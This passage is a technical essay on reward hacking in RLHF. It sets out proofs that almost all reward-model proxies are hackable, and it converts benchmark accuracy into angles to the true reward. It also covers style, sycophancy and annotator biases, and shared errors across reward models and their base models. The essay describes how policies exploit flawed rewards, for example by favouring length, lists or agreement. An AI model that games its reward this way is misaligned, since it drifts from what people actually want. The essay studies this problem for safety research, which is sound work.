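Modern language models mostly avoid such kinks. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the internal states of a standard transformer are real-analytic in its parameters if its activation functions are real-analytic. The paper also reports that 18 well-known models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, all use real-analytic activation functions in their feed-forward layers. A reward model computes the reward from its internal states with a linear layer, so the reward is real-analytic in the parameters too.

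Nikolaou and colleagues show that two different texts produce the same internal state at the last token only on a set of parameters of measure zero. They prove this by finding, for each pair of texts, one parameter setting that gives the two texts different states. They do not discuss reward functions, but their construction also shows that h is not zero everywhere. Suppose reply c ends with a different token from a, b and d. We can set the transformer's layers to pass the last token's embedding (the vector that represents it) through unchanged, and choose the embeddings and the output layer so that c scores 1 and the other three score 0. Then h equals R(a) − R(b), which is not zero. When the texts end with the same token, Nikolaou and colleagues use an attention head to bring forward information from an earlier token.

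For reward models of this kind, almost every parameter setting gives a proxy that is hackable with respect to any given non-trivial true reward over all stochastic policies. This holds whether or not the network can represent the true reward.

### Whether training keeps the density

Training could in principle move every starting value of the parameters onto a set of measure zero. Suppose training the curved network means minimising (θ − 2)² by gradient descent, which replaces θ at each step by θ − η · 2(θ − 2), where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the new value is 2 whatever θ was, so one step produces an equivalent reward model with probability one. With η = 0.25, each step halves the distance between θ and 2. After 20 steps the distance is about a millionth of its starting value, but it is zero only if θ started at 2.

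The collapse happens only at exceptional step sizes, such as η = 0.5. One gradient step scales small volumes by a factor of |det(I − ηH)|, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At any one parameter setting, this determinant is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it is zero for at most as many step sizes as there are parameters. If the loss is analytic, then for every other step size the determinant is zero only on a set of measure zero. The step therefore can't flatten a region with volume, and the parameters still have a density after any finite number of steps. The usual loss for reward models, −log σ of the difference between two scores, is analytic, so this result applies to it.

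Nikolaou and colleagues prove the result for language models trained from random initial parameters with the standard cross-entropy loss, any step sizes between 0 and 1, and any training batches. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) extends it to other analytic losses and to activation functions with kinks, for almost all step sizes. The parameter distribution of a ReLU network thus keeps its density during training, although the dichotomy for h can still fail, as it does for the kinked network. Neither theorem covers Adam, a popular optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients.

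All these guarantees are for a finite number of steps. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also limits itself to finitely many steps when it concludes that training almost surely avoids parameters at which two texts share an internal state. In the limit of infinite training, the curved network with η = 0.25 reaches θ = 2. Training can therefore get arbitrarily close to equivalence even when the probability of reaching it is zero at every finite step.

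### Starting from one fixed checkpoint

When developers build a reward model on a pretrained language model, only the few thousand weights of the added output layer are initialized randomly. The billions of others start at fixed values, so the initial distribution lies on a lower-dimensional subset of parameter space and has no density over the full space. The theorems about training therefore do not apply as they stand.

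One could treat the checkpoint as random too, since pretraining also began with random parameters. The conclusion would then hold with probability one over pretraining and reward-model training together. That does not guarantee that it holds for reward models built on a particular checkpoint, because the probability covers all the checkpoints that pretraining could have produced.

A better argument holds the checkpoint, the training data, their order and the number of steps fixed. If the network and the loss are analytic, each training step is an analytic map, and so is a sequence of steps. The final scores, and therefore h, are then analytic functions of the output layer's initial weights. So either every initial output layer leads to a reward model with h = 0, or almost none does. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one initial output layer from which training ends with a score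 difference in the wrong proportion.

Before training starts, each reply's score is the inner product of the output layer's weights with the checkpoint's internal state for that reply. If two replies had the same state, every output layer would give them the same score. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts in six pretrained models, in about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical states. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model, they took the ten texts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. They again found no identical states in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

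The argument needs some continuous randomness. If developers set the output layer's initial weights to zero, the only remaining randomness may be the order of the data. The data can be ordered in only finitely many ways, so the resulting distribution has no density. We must then check whether each reward model is exactly equivalent to the true reward, which Theorem 1 allows in either case.

### When the policy is a network too

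The policy set raises a similar problem. For one prompt and ten-token replies, a policy is a list of about 10^47 probabilities. A language model has far fewer parameters, so by the same dimension count, the policies it can represent have no volume among all policies. Every open set has volume, so the representable policies contain no open set. Theorem 1 requires one, so it does not apply to them as stated.

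A true reward function and a proxy that are hackable over all policies can be equivalent over the policies a network can represent. Suppose the policy network gives two replies equal probability whatever its parameters. If their true scores are 0 and 2 and the proxy scores both at 1, the proxy misjudges each reply, but its errors cancel in every policy the network can represent.

Part of the gradient proof of Theorem 1 in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies to a network's parameters. Lemma 2 states that if some direction raises one return and lowers the other, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders. The proof requires only that both returns are smooth and that small steps in every direction are possible. Both conditions hold for a network's parameters. The paper applies the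 lemma to action probabilities, so extending it to network parameters is an inference from the proof.

Let g_T and g_P be the gradients of the true return and the proxy return with respect to the policy's parameters. If they are not parallel at some setting, one direction that works is

v = g_P / |g_P| − g_T / |g_T|.

If the angle between the gradients is α, a small step along v raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, each at sin(α/2) times its fastest possible rate. Such a step exists for any nonzero α, however small. The pair is therefore hackable over the network's policies, and also over those within any positive KL limit of the policy at that setting.

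When the set of replies is finite and the policy network is analytic, if the gradients g_T and g_P are non-parallel at one setting of the policy's parameters, they are non-parallel at almost every setting. This is because |g_T|² |g_P|² − (g_T · g_P)² is then an analytic function of the parameters, and it is zero exactly when the gradients are parallel or one of them is zero. An analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

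Lemma 3 does not carry over to a network's policies. It shows that, for the set of all policies, the true and proxy returns must be equivalent if their gradients point the same way at every policy. The proof joins any two policies with equal true return by a path along which the true return stays constant. Because the gradients are parallel, the proxy return stays constant too. Such a path always exists among all policies that give every action a positive probability, because their visit counts form a convex set, and a flat slice through a convex set is connected. A network's policies can form a curved surface, and a slice through that may be in several pieces, so the path may not exist.

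For example, let the true scores of three replies A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy's scores 1, 0 and 2. A policy with one parameter t, between −1 and 1, gives C with probability 1 − t². It divides the rest between A and B in the proportions (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2. The returns are

J_true(t) = 2 − 1.5t² + 0.5t³ and J_proxy(t) = 2 − 1.5t² − 0.5t³.

Both returns rise as t moves towards 0 from either side, so a small step towards or away from 0 never raises one return while lowering the other. However, the policy at t = −1 always gives A, the policy at t = 1 always gives B, and the two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders. Two distant policies can therefore form a hackable pair even when the gradients agree everywhere. The pair does no harm here, because gradient ascent on the proxy ends at C from any starting point.

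### Rounding, ties and small reversals

Computers store parameters and scores with finite precision, so a real network has finitely many parameter settings and, strictly speaking, a probability distribution over them has no density. If a reward model outputs a 16-bit number, it can give at most 65,536 different scores to 10^47 replies, so at least 10^42 replies must share the same score. With rounding, three replies can get scores of exactly 0, 1 and 2 with positive probability. Exact proportions across all 10^47 replies are far less likely, but the theorems no longer show that their probability is zero, and they give no estimate of it.

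Nikolaou and colleagues accept that rounding takes a model outside their proof. They tested it by compressing the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no two texts with the same internal state. In the three models they compared directly, the smallest distance between states grew. These results are weak evidence about reward models, because an internal state has thousands of coordinates in which two texts can differ and a score has one.

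Many natural true rewards contain many ties. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one ties all correct answers, however they are worded. For two tied replies c and d, h(θ) = 0 requires the reward model to give them exactly the same score. Almost every parameter setting gives them different scores, but often the difference hardly matters. Suppose the true scores are 0, 1 and 1 and the proxy's are 0, 1 and 1.01. Among the three deterministic policies, the proxy breaks a tie but does not reverse any ranking. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a refinement of the true reward. The proxy does reverse the ranking of some stochastic policies, but no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by more than 0.01.

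The gradient argument also doesn't show how large the mismatch is, because it applies whether the two gradients are 1 degree or 120 degrees apart. At 1 degree, a small step along the proxy's gradient raises the true return at 99.98% of the fastest possible rate, while at 120 degrees it lowers the true return at half the fastest possible rate.

Limiting the size of reversals requires an assumption about the proxy's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits them by making such an assumption about errors in a model of the environment, and its reasoning carries over to rewards. Suppose that, after suitable rescaling, the proxy's score for every reply is within B of the true score. Then the two expected returns differ by at most B under every policy. So one policy cannot have a return more than B higher than another's under the true reward and more than B lower under the proxy, because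 the differences between true and proxy returns for the two policies would then add up to more than 2B. This bound holds for any policy set, including the policies of a network. For the curved network, drawing θ from a bell curve around 2 with a width of one millionth would typically give a value of B about a million times smaller than a width of 1 would, but equivalence has probability zero in both cases.

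## How far is a preference-trained reward model from a random draw?

A trained reward model is almost never exactly equivalent to the true reward, but it may be close to equivalent or far from it. The extreme case is a proxy whose scores for different replies are independent draws from the same bell curve. Such a proxy is unrelated to the true reward, its mistake on one reply doesn't help predict its mistake on another, and a second proxy drawn the same way is unrelated to the first. Reward models trained on human preferences differ from this proxy in all three respects.

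### Turning agreement into an angle

Once we remove their trivial parts, equivalent reward functions point in the same direction, so the angle between two reward functions measures how far they are from equivalence. We can't compute this angle for a real reward model, because we would need the true score of every reply. But we can estimate it from how often the reward model and the true reward agree about which of two replies is better.

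A reward function r ranks one policy above another if r · d is positive, where d is the difference between their visit counts. Suppose the comparisons probe all directions evenly, so that d is equally likely to point anywhere. Only the part of d that lies in the plane of the two reward functions affects the outcome, and this part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. If the angle between the functions is θ, they disagree when it falls into either of two opposite wedges, each θ wide. The wedges take up 2θ of the full 360 degrees, so the functions disagree with probability θ/180. If they agree on a share p of comparisons, then

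θ = (1 − p) · 180 degrees.

The cosine of θ is the correlation between the two functions. Agreement of 50%, the level of a coin toss, means an angle of 90 degrees and a correlation of zero. Agreement of 75% means 45 degrees and a correlation of 0.71, and 90% means 18 degrees and 0.95. The same formula holds for comparisons between single replies if we pick the replies at random and their true and proxy scores jointly follow a bell curve.

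Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have an average correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a random proxy ranks pairs the same way as the true reward 50% of the time, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The chance that its correlation with the true reward reaches 0.71 is less than one in 10^1,500. In two dimensions, as with three replies to one prompt, a random proxy reaches that correlation a quarter of the time.

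### What benchmarks measure

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with replies that people or tests have labelled as better or worse. When the replies come in pairs, a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better reply higher.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025) reports results for its own reward models and many earlier ones. The table applies the yardstick to its strongest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and to INF-ORM, an earlier model with 70 billion. The human-preference set of the PPE benchmark measures agreement with people's choices. JudgeBench contains 620 difficult pairs, mostly about facts, logic, mathematics and code, in which one reply is objectively more correct. RM-Bench varies the style of the replies, and RewardBench is the oldest and most widely used of the four.

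| Benchmark | INF-ORM, accuracy | Angle | Skywork-Reward-V2, accuracy | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 64.2% | 64° | 79.8% | 36° |
| JudgeBench | 70.2% | 54° | 83.4% | 30° |
| RM-Bench | 75.4% | 44° | 96.0% | 7° |
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 9° | 97.8% | 4° |

The largest angle in the table, 64 degrees, corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. In 10,000 dimensions, this is 43 standard deviations from the expected correlation for a random proxy. The newer model's angles of 36 and 30 degrees correspond to correlations of 0.81 and 0.87. Even allowing for large errors in the reference measure, these reward models are not independent of what people prefer or of which answers are correct.

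The developer reported these figures itself, but later work uses them for comparison. *Skill-RM* (2026), which proposes a language-model judge, lists a slightly weaker version of the same reward model at 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above the other learned reward models it shows. The paper's own best judge scores 85.2%.

If the comparisons probed all directions evenly, a reward model would have the same angle on every benchmark that measures the same true reward. But Skywork-Reward-V2's angle ranges from 4 to 36 degrees across benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in what they count as better, and their pairs are far from random directions. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RewardBench scores are close to saturation, and the benchmark's design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench doesn't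 consistently go with better results on other benchmarks.

The pairs also don't cover the space of replies. Benchmarks use plausible replies, usually written by a language model, while most of the 10^47 possible ten-token replies are gibberish. An angle of 30 degrees on JudgeBench is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model scores text unlike the benchmark's.

Noisy labels can make the angle look too large. Suppose annotators pick the truly better reply 85% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would agree with them on only 85% of pairs. If a reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, and p is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the true reward, its measured accuracy is 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p). A measured accuracy of 80% then gives p = 93%, which reduces the estimated angle from 36 degrees to 13. But if the reward model has learned the annotators' mistakes,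 some of its measured accuracy comes from pairs they both get wrong, so this correction overestimates p and makes the angle look too small.

The yardstick also requires pairwise comparisons, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) says that RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, mainly tests whether a reward model picks the best of four replies. A random scorer therefore gets 25%. Liu and colleagues report 84.1% for the slightly weaker version of their 8-billion-parameter model. If every item had this form, the model would rank the best reply above a randomly chosen worse one in 84% to 95% of cases. The rate would be at least 84% because each correct pick ranks the best reply above all three others, and at most 95% because each wrong pick ranks it below at least one. The angle would then be between 10 and 29 degrees.

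### Errors that follow style

RM-Bench shows how much a single angle can leave out. Each of its 1,327 items has one prompt, three versions of a better reply and three versions of a worse one. The versions differ in style, including length and formatting. The nine pairs of a better and a worse reply fall into three groups of three: easy, where the better reply has the more elaborate style; normal, where the styles match; and hard, where the worse reply has the more elaborate style.

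Liu and colleagues report that Skywork's previous reward model, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scored 88.9% on the easy pairs, 71.9% on the normal ones and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than chance. By the yardstick, these scores would correspond to angles of 20, 51 and 104 degrees. Errors spread evenly over all directions would have lowered the model's accuracy equally in all three groups, because they don't depend on which reply has the more elaborate style.

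The three figures fit a simple model in which the difference between two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In this model, better content adds 0.58 to a reply's average lead and more elaborate style adds roughly 0.7, so style counted for slightly more than content. For the newest Skywork model, which scored 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%, the same calculation gives content a weight of about 1.9 and style a weight between 0.1 and 0.4. Better data has made the style error much smaller without removing it. INF-ORM is much larger than either model but scored only 54.0% on the hard pairs, so size alone does not solve the problem.

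Length is the best-known of these errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style-related errors, including one for character count and one for paragraph count, and notes that reward models often score long replies highly whether or not they help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer replies are over-represented among those that annotators chose in preference datasets. Reward models can learn to favor length from these data because it predicts the label, even though it is not what makes a reply good.

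Researchers have since found many more such features. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists several, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, answer position, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on seven superficial features, including appeals to authority, an assertive tone, sentiment and sycophancy, which it defines as preferring replies that agree with or defer to the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models show sycophancy and overconfidence. They are also sensitive to the writing style of particular language models, so they can favour familiar phrasing over quality.

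The features are also correlated with one another, which makes them hard to remove one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct a reward model for length, training pressure moves to other features that correlate with quality in the data. The most likely substitutes are sycophancy and expressed confidence.

These patterns matter because a policy's expected return is an average over many replies. If a reward model's errors were independent from one reply to the next, with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that spread its probability evenly over 10,000 replies would have an average error of only about 0.01, because the errors would mostly cancel. But if the reward model scores every long reply 0.3 too high, a policy that writes only long replies has an average error of 0.3, however many different replies it spreads its probability over. An error attached to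 a feature can therefore raise the proxy reward of a whole style of writing, while independent errors can raise it much only for a policy that singles out particular replies.

### Errors that come from the annotators

Some errors are in the labels before training begins. Whether more data removes them depends on whether annotators err in the same direction.

Two replies may be equally good even though only one agrees with the user's opinion. If annotators sometimes press the wrong button, they still choose each reply half the time, and a reward model trained on enough labels will score the two equally. But if annotators respond to agreement as if it were worth 0.4 points, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. With a hundred labels, we can estimate this share to within about 5 percentage points, and with a million, to within 0.05. More labels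 therefore bring the reward model's score difference closer to 0.4 points, when it should be zero.

Purely random mistakes also distort the reward model. Suppose the true difference is 1 for one pair of replies and 2 for another, and annotators reverse 10% of their labels at random. With unlimited data, the reward model learns differences of 0.78 and 1.42. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the second difference is 1.82 times the first instead of twice. Random mistakes like these put a reward model slightly off the half-line of equivalent proxies, while an inclination that annotators share can make it misrank replies.

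There is evidence that annotators share such an inclination towards agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match a user's views. The paper also proposes a further source of shared error. Annotators under sustained stress may come to reward different things, and because many of them work under similar conditions, their judgements may shift together. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not yet measure the effect.

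Their statistical argument does not depend on whether stress is a cause. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if annotators err independently around it. Correlated errors also reduce the information in the data. For example, if the errors in 10,000 labels have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the average of those labels is only as precise as the average of 99 independent ones.

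Labeling conditions affect the resulting reward model. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and had the same annotators check comparisons in three ways. The score rose to 71.4 when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, to 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good reply would need, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools under a strict protocol. Some of the gain may come from fewer random mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error was systematic.

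Wrong labels are common in public data. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons, many of them labelled by language models, and discarded 14 million. They then reversed the labels on pairs from the discarded set and added these pairs to the training data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which could happen only if more of the original labels on those pairs were wrong than right.

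### Do different reward models make the same mistakes?

If every reward model were a separate random draw, two of them would agree no more often than chance. If each were instead the true reward plus independent errors, any agreement beyond chance would come from the true reward.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. They used exhaustive token search, in which they posed a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. Meta's Llama models have about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma models have about 256,000. This search avoids the selection of replies that distorts ordinary benchmarks, but only for one-token replies.

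To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. They had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to a similar question. They computed Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, reward models agreed with people on 64.5% of pairs and with one another on 77.5%. By the yardstick, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.44 and 0.76.

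If each reward model were the human ranking plus its own independent errors, two reward models would have a correlation of about 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19. Their actual correlation is about 0.76, so they depart from the human ranking in similar ways. These departures may not be errors, because the human ranking may be a poor measure of the true reward. The visitors were not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and the site asked them which of two items they ranked higher. The reward models might therefore agree because they are all close to the truth. If each had a correlation of 0.87 with the true reward, any two would have a correlation of 0.76 without any shared errors.

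But some of the shared departures are hard to defend. Visitors ranked the entry "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because identity terms appear disproportionately often in rejected or unsafe training examples, and reward models learn to give the terms themselves lower scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a controlled experiment that separated what reward models get right in common from the errors they share. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models with different seeds from each pretrained model, giving 25 reward models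 per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and judging whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with it.

On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). Eisenstein and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries of the same post. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared a pretraining seed. Random choice would give 1.6%.

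A single random summary scored 0.67 on average. The summary that a reward model chose scored 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from other reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 from those with different pretraining seeds. Because a summary's quality doesn't depend on which model scores it, the gap of 0.28 between the last two scores points to errors shared by reward models with the same pretraining seed.

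Other errors were shared across pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on single reward models and on the average of five with different pretraining seeds. On the dialogue task, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% with three of the five single models and with the average. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. Training on the average also doubled the length of the summaries, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. Averaging reward models removes the errors on which they differ, but not these shared ones. The models are old and small by current standards, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the seeds differed.

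### What the base model contributes

Current reward models differ in more than their random seed, because developers build them on language models from different companies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked what a reward model inherits from its base model, the language model it starts from. They again studied ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Llama and four on Gemma.

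Each reward model scored words from two psychology word lists as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing, in various wordings, and half asked for the worst. One list contains words for agency (pursuing individual goals), such as "success" and "skills", and words for communion (forming relationships), such as "love" and "friends". The other covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

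As answers to the positive prompts, agency words ranked higher and communion words lower in the Llama-based reward models than in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts, as expected if the difference in valuation is real. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect, and extended to the top of the rankings, where they affect policy training most. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based one included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

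The results for moral concerns were less consistent. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, the pattern clearly reversed only for care. It stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so some of these differences may reflect a general tendency to rank certain words higher regardless of the prompt.

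The 2026 paper also cites the 2025 study's finding that the choice of base model, taken alone, accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the ten reward models' token rankings differed. This figure does not isolate the base model's effect. When Christian and colleagues added each model's RewardBench rank to the analysis in 2025, rank accounted for most of the pattern and the base model added little (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for rank). The two are hard to separate with ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and all the Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th.

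The 2026 study has stronger evidence. The same difference appears in the language models before any reward-model training. On positive prompts, Llama 3.2 gave agency words a higher probability rank than Gemma 2 did, and Gemma 2 gave communion words a higher rank than Llama 3.2 did. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

Second, Christian and colleagues used the formula for the KL-regularised optimum in reverse. If a reward function turns policy π₁ into policy π₂, then up to a constant for each prompt it must be

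r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)).

The log ratio of two language models' token probabilities therefore acts as a reward function that would train one model into the other. The researchers multiplied this log ratio by the average of the two probabilities so that tokens neither model would ever produce did not dominate. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, the reward function that would train the Gemma model into the Llama model scored "Freedom" above "Love".

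Third, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), with identical data and settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another. On the first dataset, the difference between the two reward models was greatest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then levelled off above zero.

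The quantity of data mattered more than its source. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models together on agency and communion. A third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's and still differed from the other two at 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models by other developers, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. But their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

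These runs trained only a small set of weights added to the base models, which may also have made the base models' leanings last longer. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million comparisons, about 245 times as many as the largest of these runs, and nobody has reported whether a difference between base models persists with that much data. On smaller datasets, at least, two developers who use the same comparisons but different base models get systematically different reward models. If a policy is built on the same base model as its reward model, the two may also share these leanings.

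Developers who use the same base model or similar data get similar errors. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench directly or indirectly used the same base model or had very similar training data, so comparing one of these reward models with another is far from an independent check. The part of a reward model that changes with the seed most resembles a random draw, and it is not negligible. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with the same pretraining and the same comparisons, but different fine-tuning seeds, still disagreed about the best of 64 summaries 57% of the time.

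## What changes when the reward model and the policy share a base model?

A reward model inherits biases from the language model it starts from, and the policy often starts from the same one. The two may therefore share biases, which would not happen with a proxy drawn independently of the policy. Whether this makes the reward model safer or more dangerous to optimise depends on which replies it overrates and how often the policy produces them.

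### Why developers often start from one model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models to continue stories and summarise texts in ways that people preferred. They started both the policy and the reward model from the same 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, because a reward model needs to understand language.

They also tried training the policy and the reward model as one network with two outputs. They hoped that policy training would improve the reward model and keep it strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Several attempts failed because the amounts of data were so unequal. The policy trained on 2 million episodes, but the reward model had at most 60,000 human labels. To match the policy's training, the reward model would have had to reuse the same labels many times and would have overfitted.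 They therefore trained two separate networks that shared only their starting point.

Developers still have practical reasons to use the same base model for the reward model and the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) in their policy-training experiments, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the finished model. Qwen2.5's developers trained their own reward model (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024).

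But the policy's base model may not make the most accurate reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard used a Llama 3 model as their base, and that replacing it with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. Researchers also pair reward models with policies from other model families. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used one Llama-based reward model to train both a Llama policy and a Qwen policy. These examples all involve open models, and developers of closed commercial models may work differently.

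A reward model and a policy can share a base to different degrees. They may start from the same checkpoint, as in Ziegler et al., or from checkpoints with the same pretraining but different later training. Or they may come from the same model family but differ in size. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a project that used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because reward models with up to 175 billion parameters were unstable and needed a lot of compute.

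### Protection or amplification?

There are two opposed hypotheses about what sharing does:

- Protection: the reward model is most reliable on the kind of text its base model would write. A policy with the same base rarely produces anything else, so it rarely reaches replies on which the reward model errs wildly.
- Amplification: the policy already favours the replies that the reward model overrates, so training strengthens a habit the policy had from the start. The policy can also represent the features that the reward model mistakes for quality, which makes them easy to learn.

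A simple case shows that both can be true of the same error. Let R be the true reward, and suppose the reward model adds c times the log-probability of the reply under the reference policy:

r(x, y) = R(x, y) + c · log π_ref(y | x).

If c is positive, the reward model overrates replies to which the reference policy assigns high probability. A positive c is an assumption, but it has some support. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the same internal states that the reward model starts with, and the value differences that reward models inherit from their base models also appear in those probabilities.

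The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β) and then normalises. Since exp((c/β) · log π_ref) equals π_ref to the power c/β, the optimum is

p(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + c/β) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Suppose a prompt has two equally good replies, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Optimising the true reward would leave these probabilities unchanged. With c = β, optimising the learned reward squares them to 0.64 and 0.04, which normalise to 0.94 and 0.06. With c = 3β, it raises them to the fourth power, giving the more common reply a probability of 0.996 after normalisation. Weakening the KL penalty lowers β, which increases the exponent.

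We can also rewrite the objective. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's replies, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The average of log π_ref over the policy's replies equals −KL(π ‖ π_ref) − H(π), so the objective becomes

average true reward − (β + c) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − c · H(π).

The error therefore both strengthens the KL penalty from β to β + c, as the protection hypothesis predicts, and penalises variety, as the amplification hypothesis predicts.

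When the two replies are equally good, training loses only variety. But suppose the rarer reply is better by Δ. Compared with the reference policy, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better reply by exp((Δ − c · log 4)/β), where 4 is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. Training therefore raises the better reply's probability only if Δ is greater than about 1.39c, so a large enough shared error makes training favour the worse reply. A smaller β makes the shift larger without changing its direction. With Δ = 1, the better reply's probability rises if c = 0.5. If c = 1, it falls from 20% to 15% at β = 1 and to 5% at β = 0.25.

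Under this model of the error, a positive c favours short replies, because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens and falls with almost every token added. Real reward models, however, more often overrate long replies. Any leanings that a reward model and a policy share probably concern features such as tone and vocabulary more than the total probability of a reply. The reward model could also lean the other way, with a negative c. If c = −β, the exponent is zero, and the two equally good replies end up at 50% each.

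### Errors that ignore the reference policy

Independent errors have a different effect. Suppose all the replies to a prompt are equally good, and the reference policy gives one ordinary reply 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 10,000 rare ones. The reward model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.5.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(2 × its error), then normalises. An overrated reply gains more probability than an equally underrated one loses, so the average factor over the 10,000 rare replies is about 7.4 rather than 1. The ordinary reply has only one error. If that error is zero, its factor is 1, and the rare replies' total share rises from 10% to about 45%. Much of that share goes to the most overrated ones. If rare replies tend to be bad in ways the reward model misses,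 the true reward falls.

If the reward model also has the log-probability error with c = β, the optimal policy weights each reply by the square of its reference probability before the independent errors are applied. The ordinary reply then has a weight of 0.81, and the 10,000 rare replies have a combined weight of one millionth. With the independent errors included, the rare replies' share is about 0.001%. A shared bias toward common replies can keep a policy away from rare replies that independent errors would favor, but only by strengthening its preference for common replies, good or bad.

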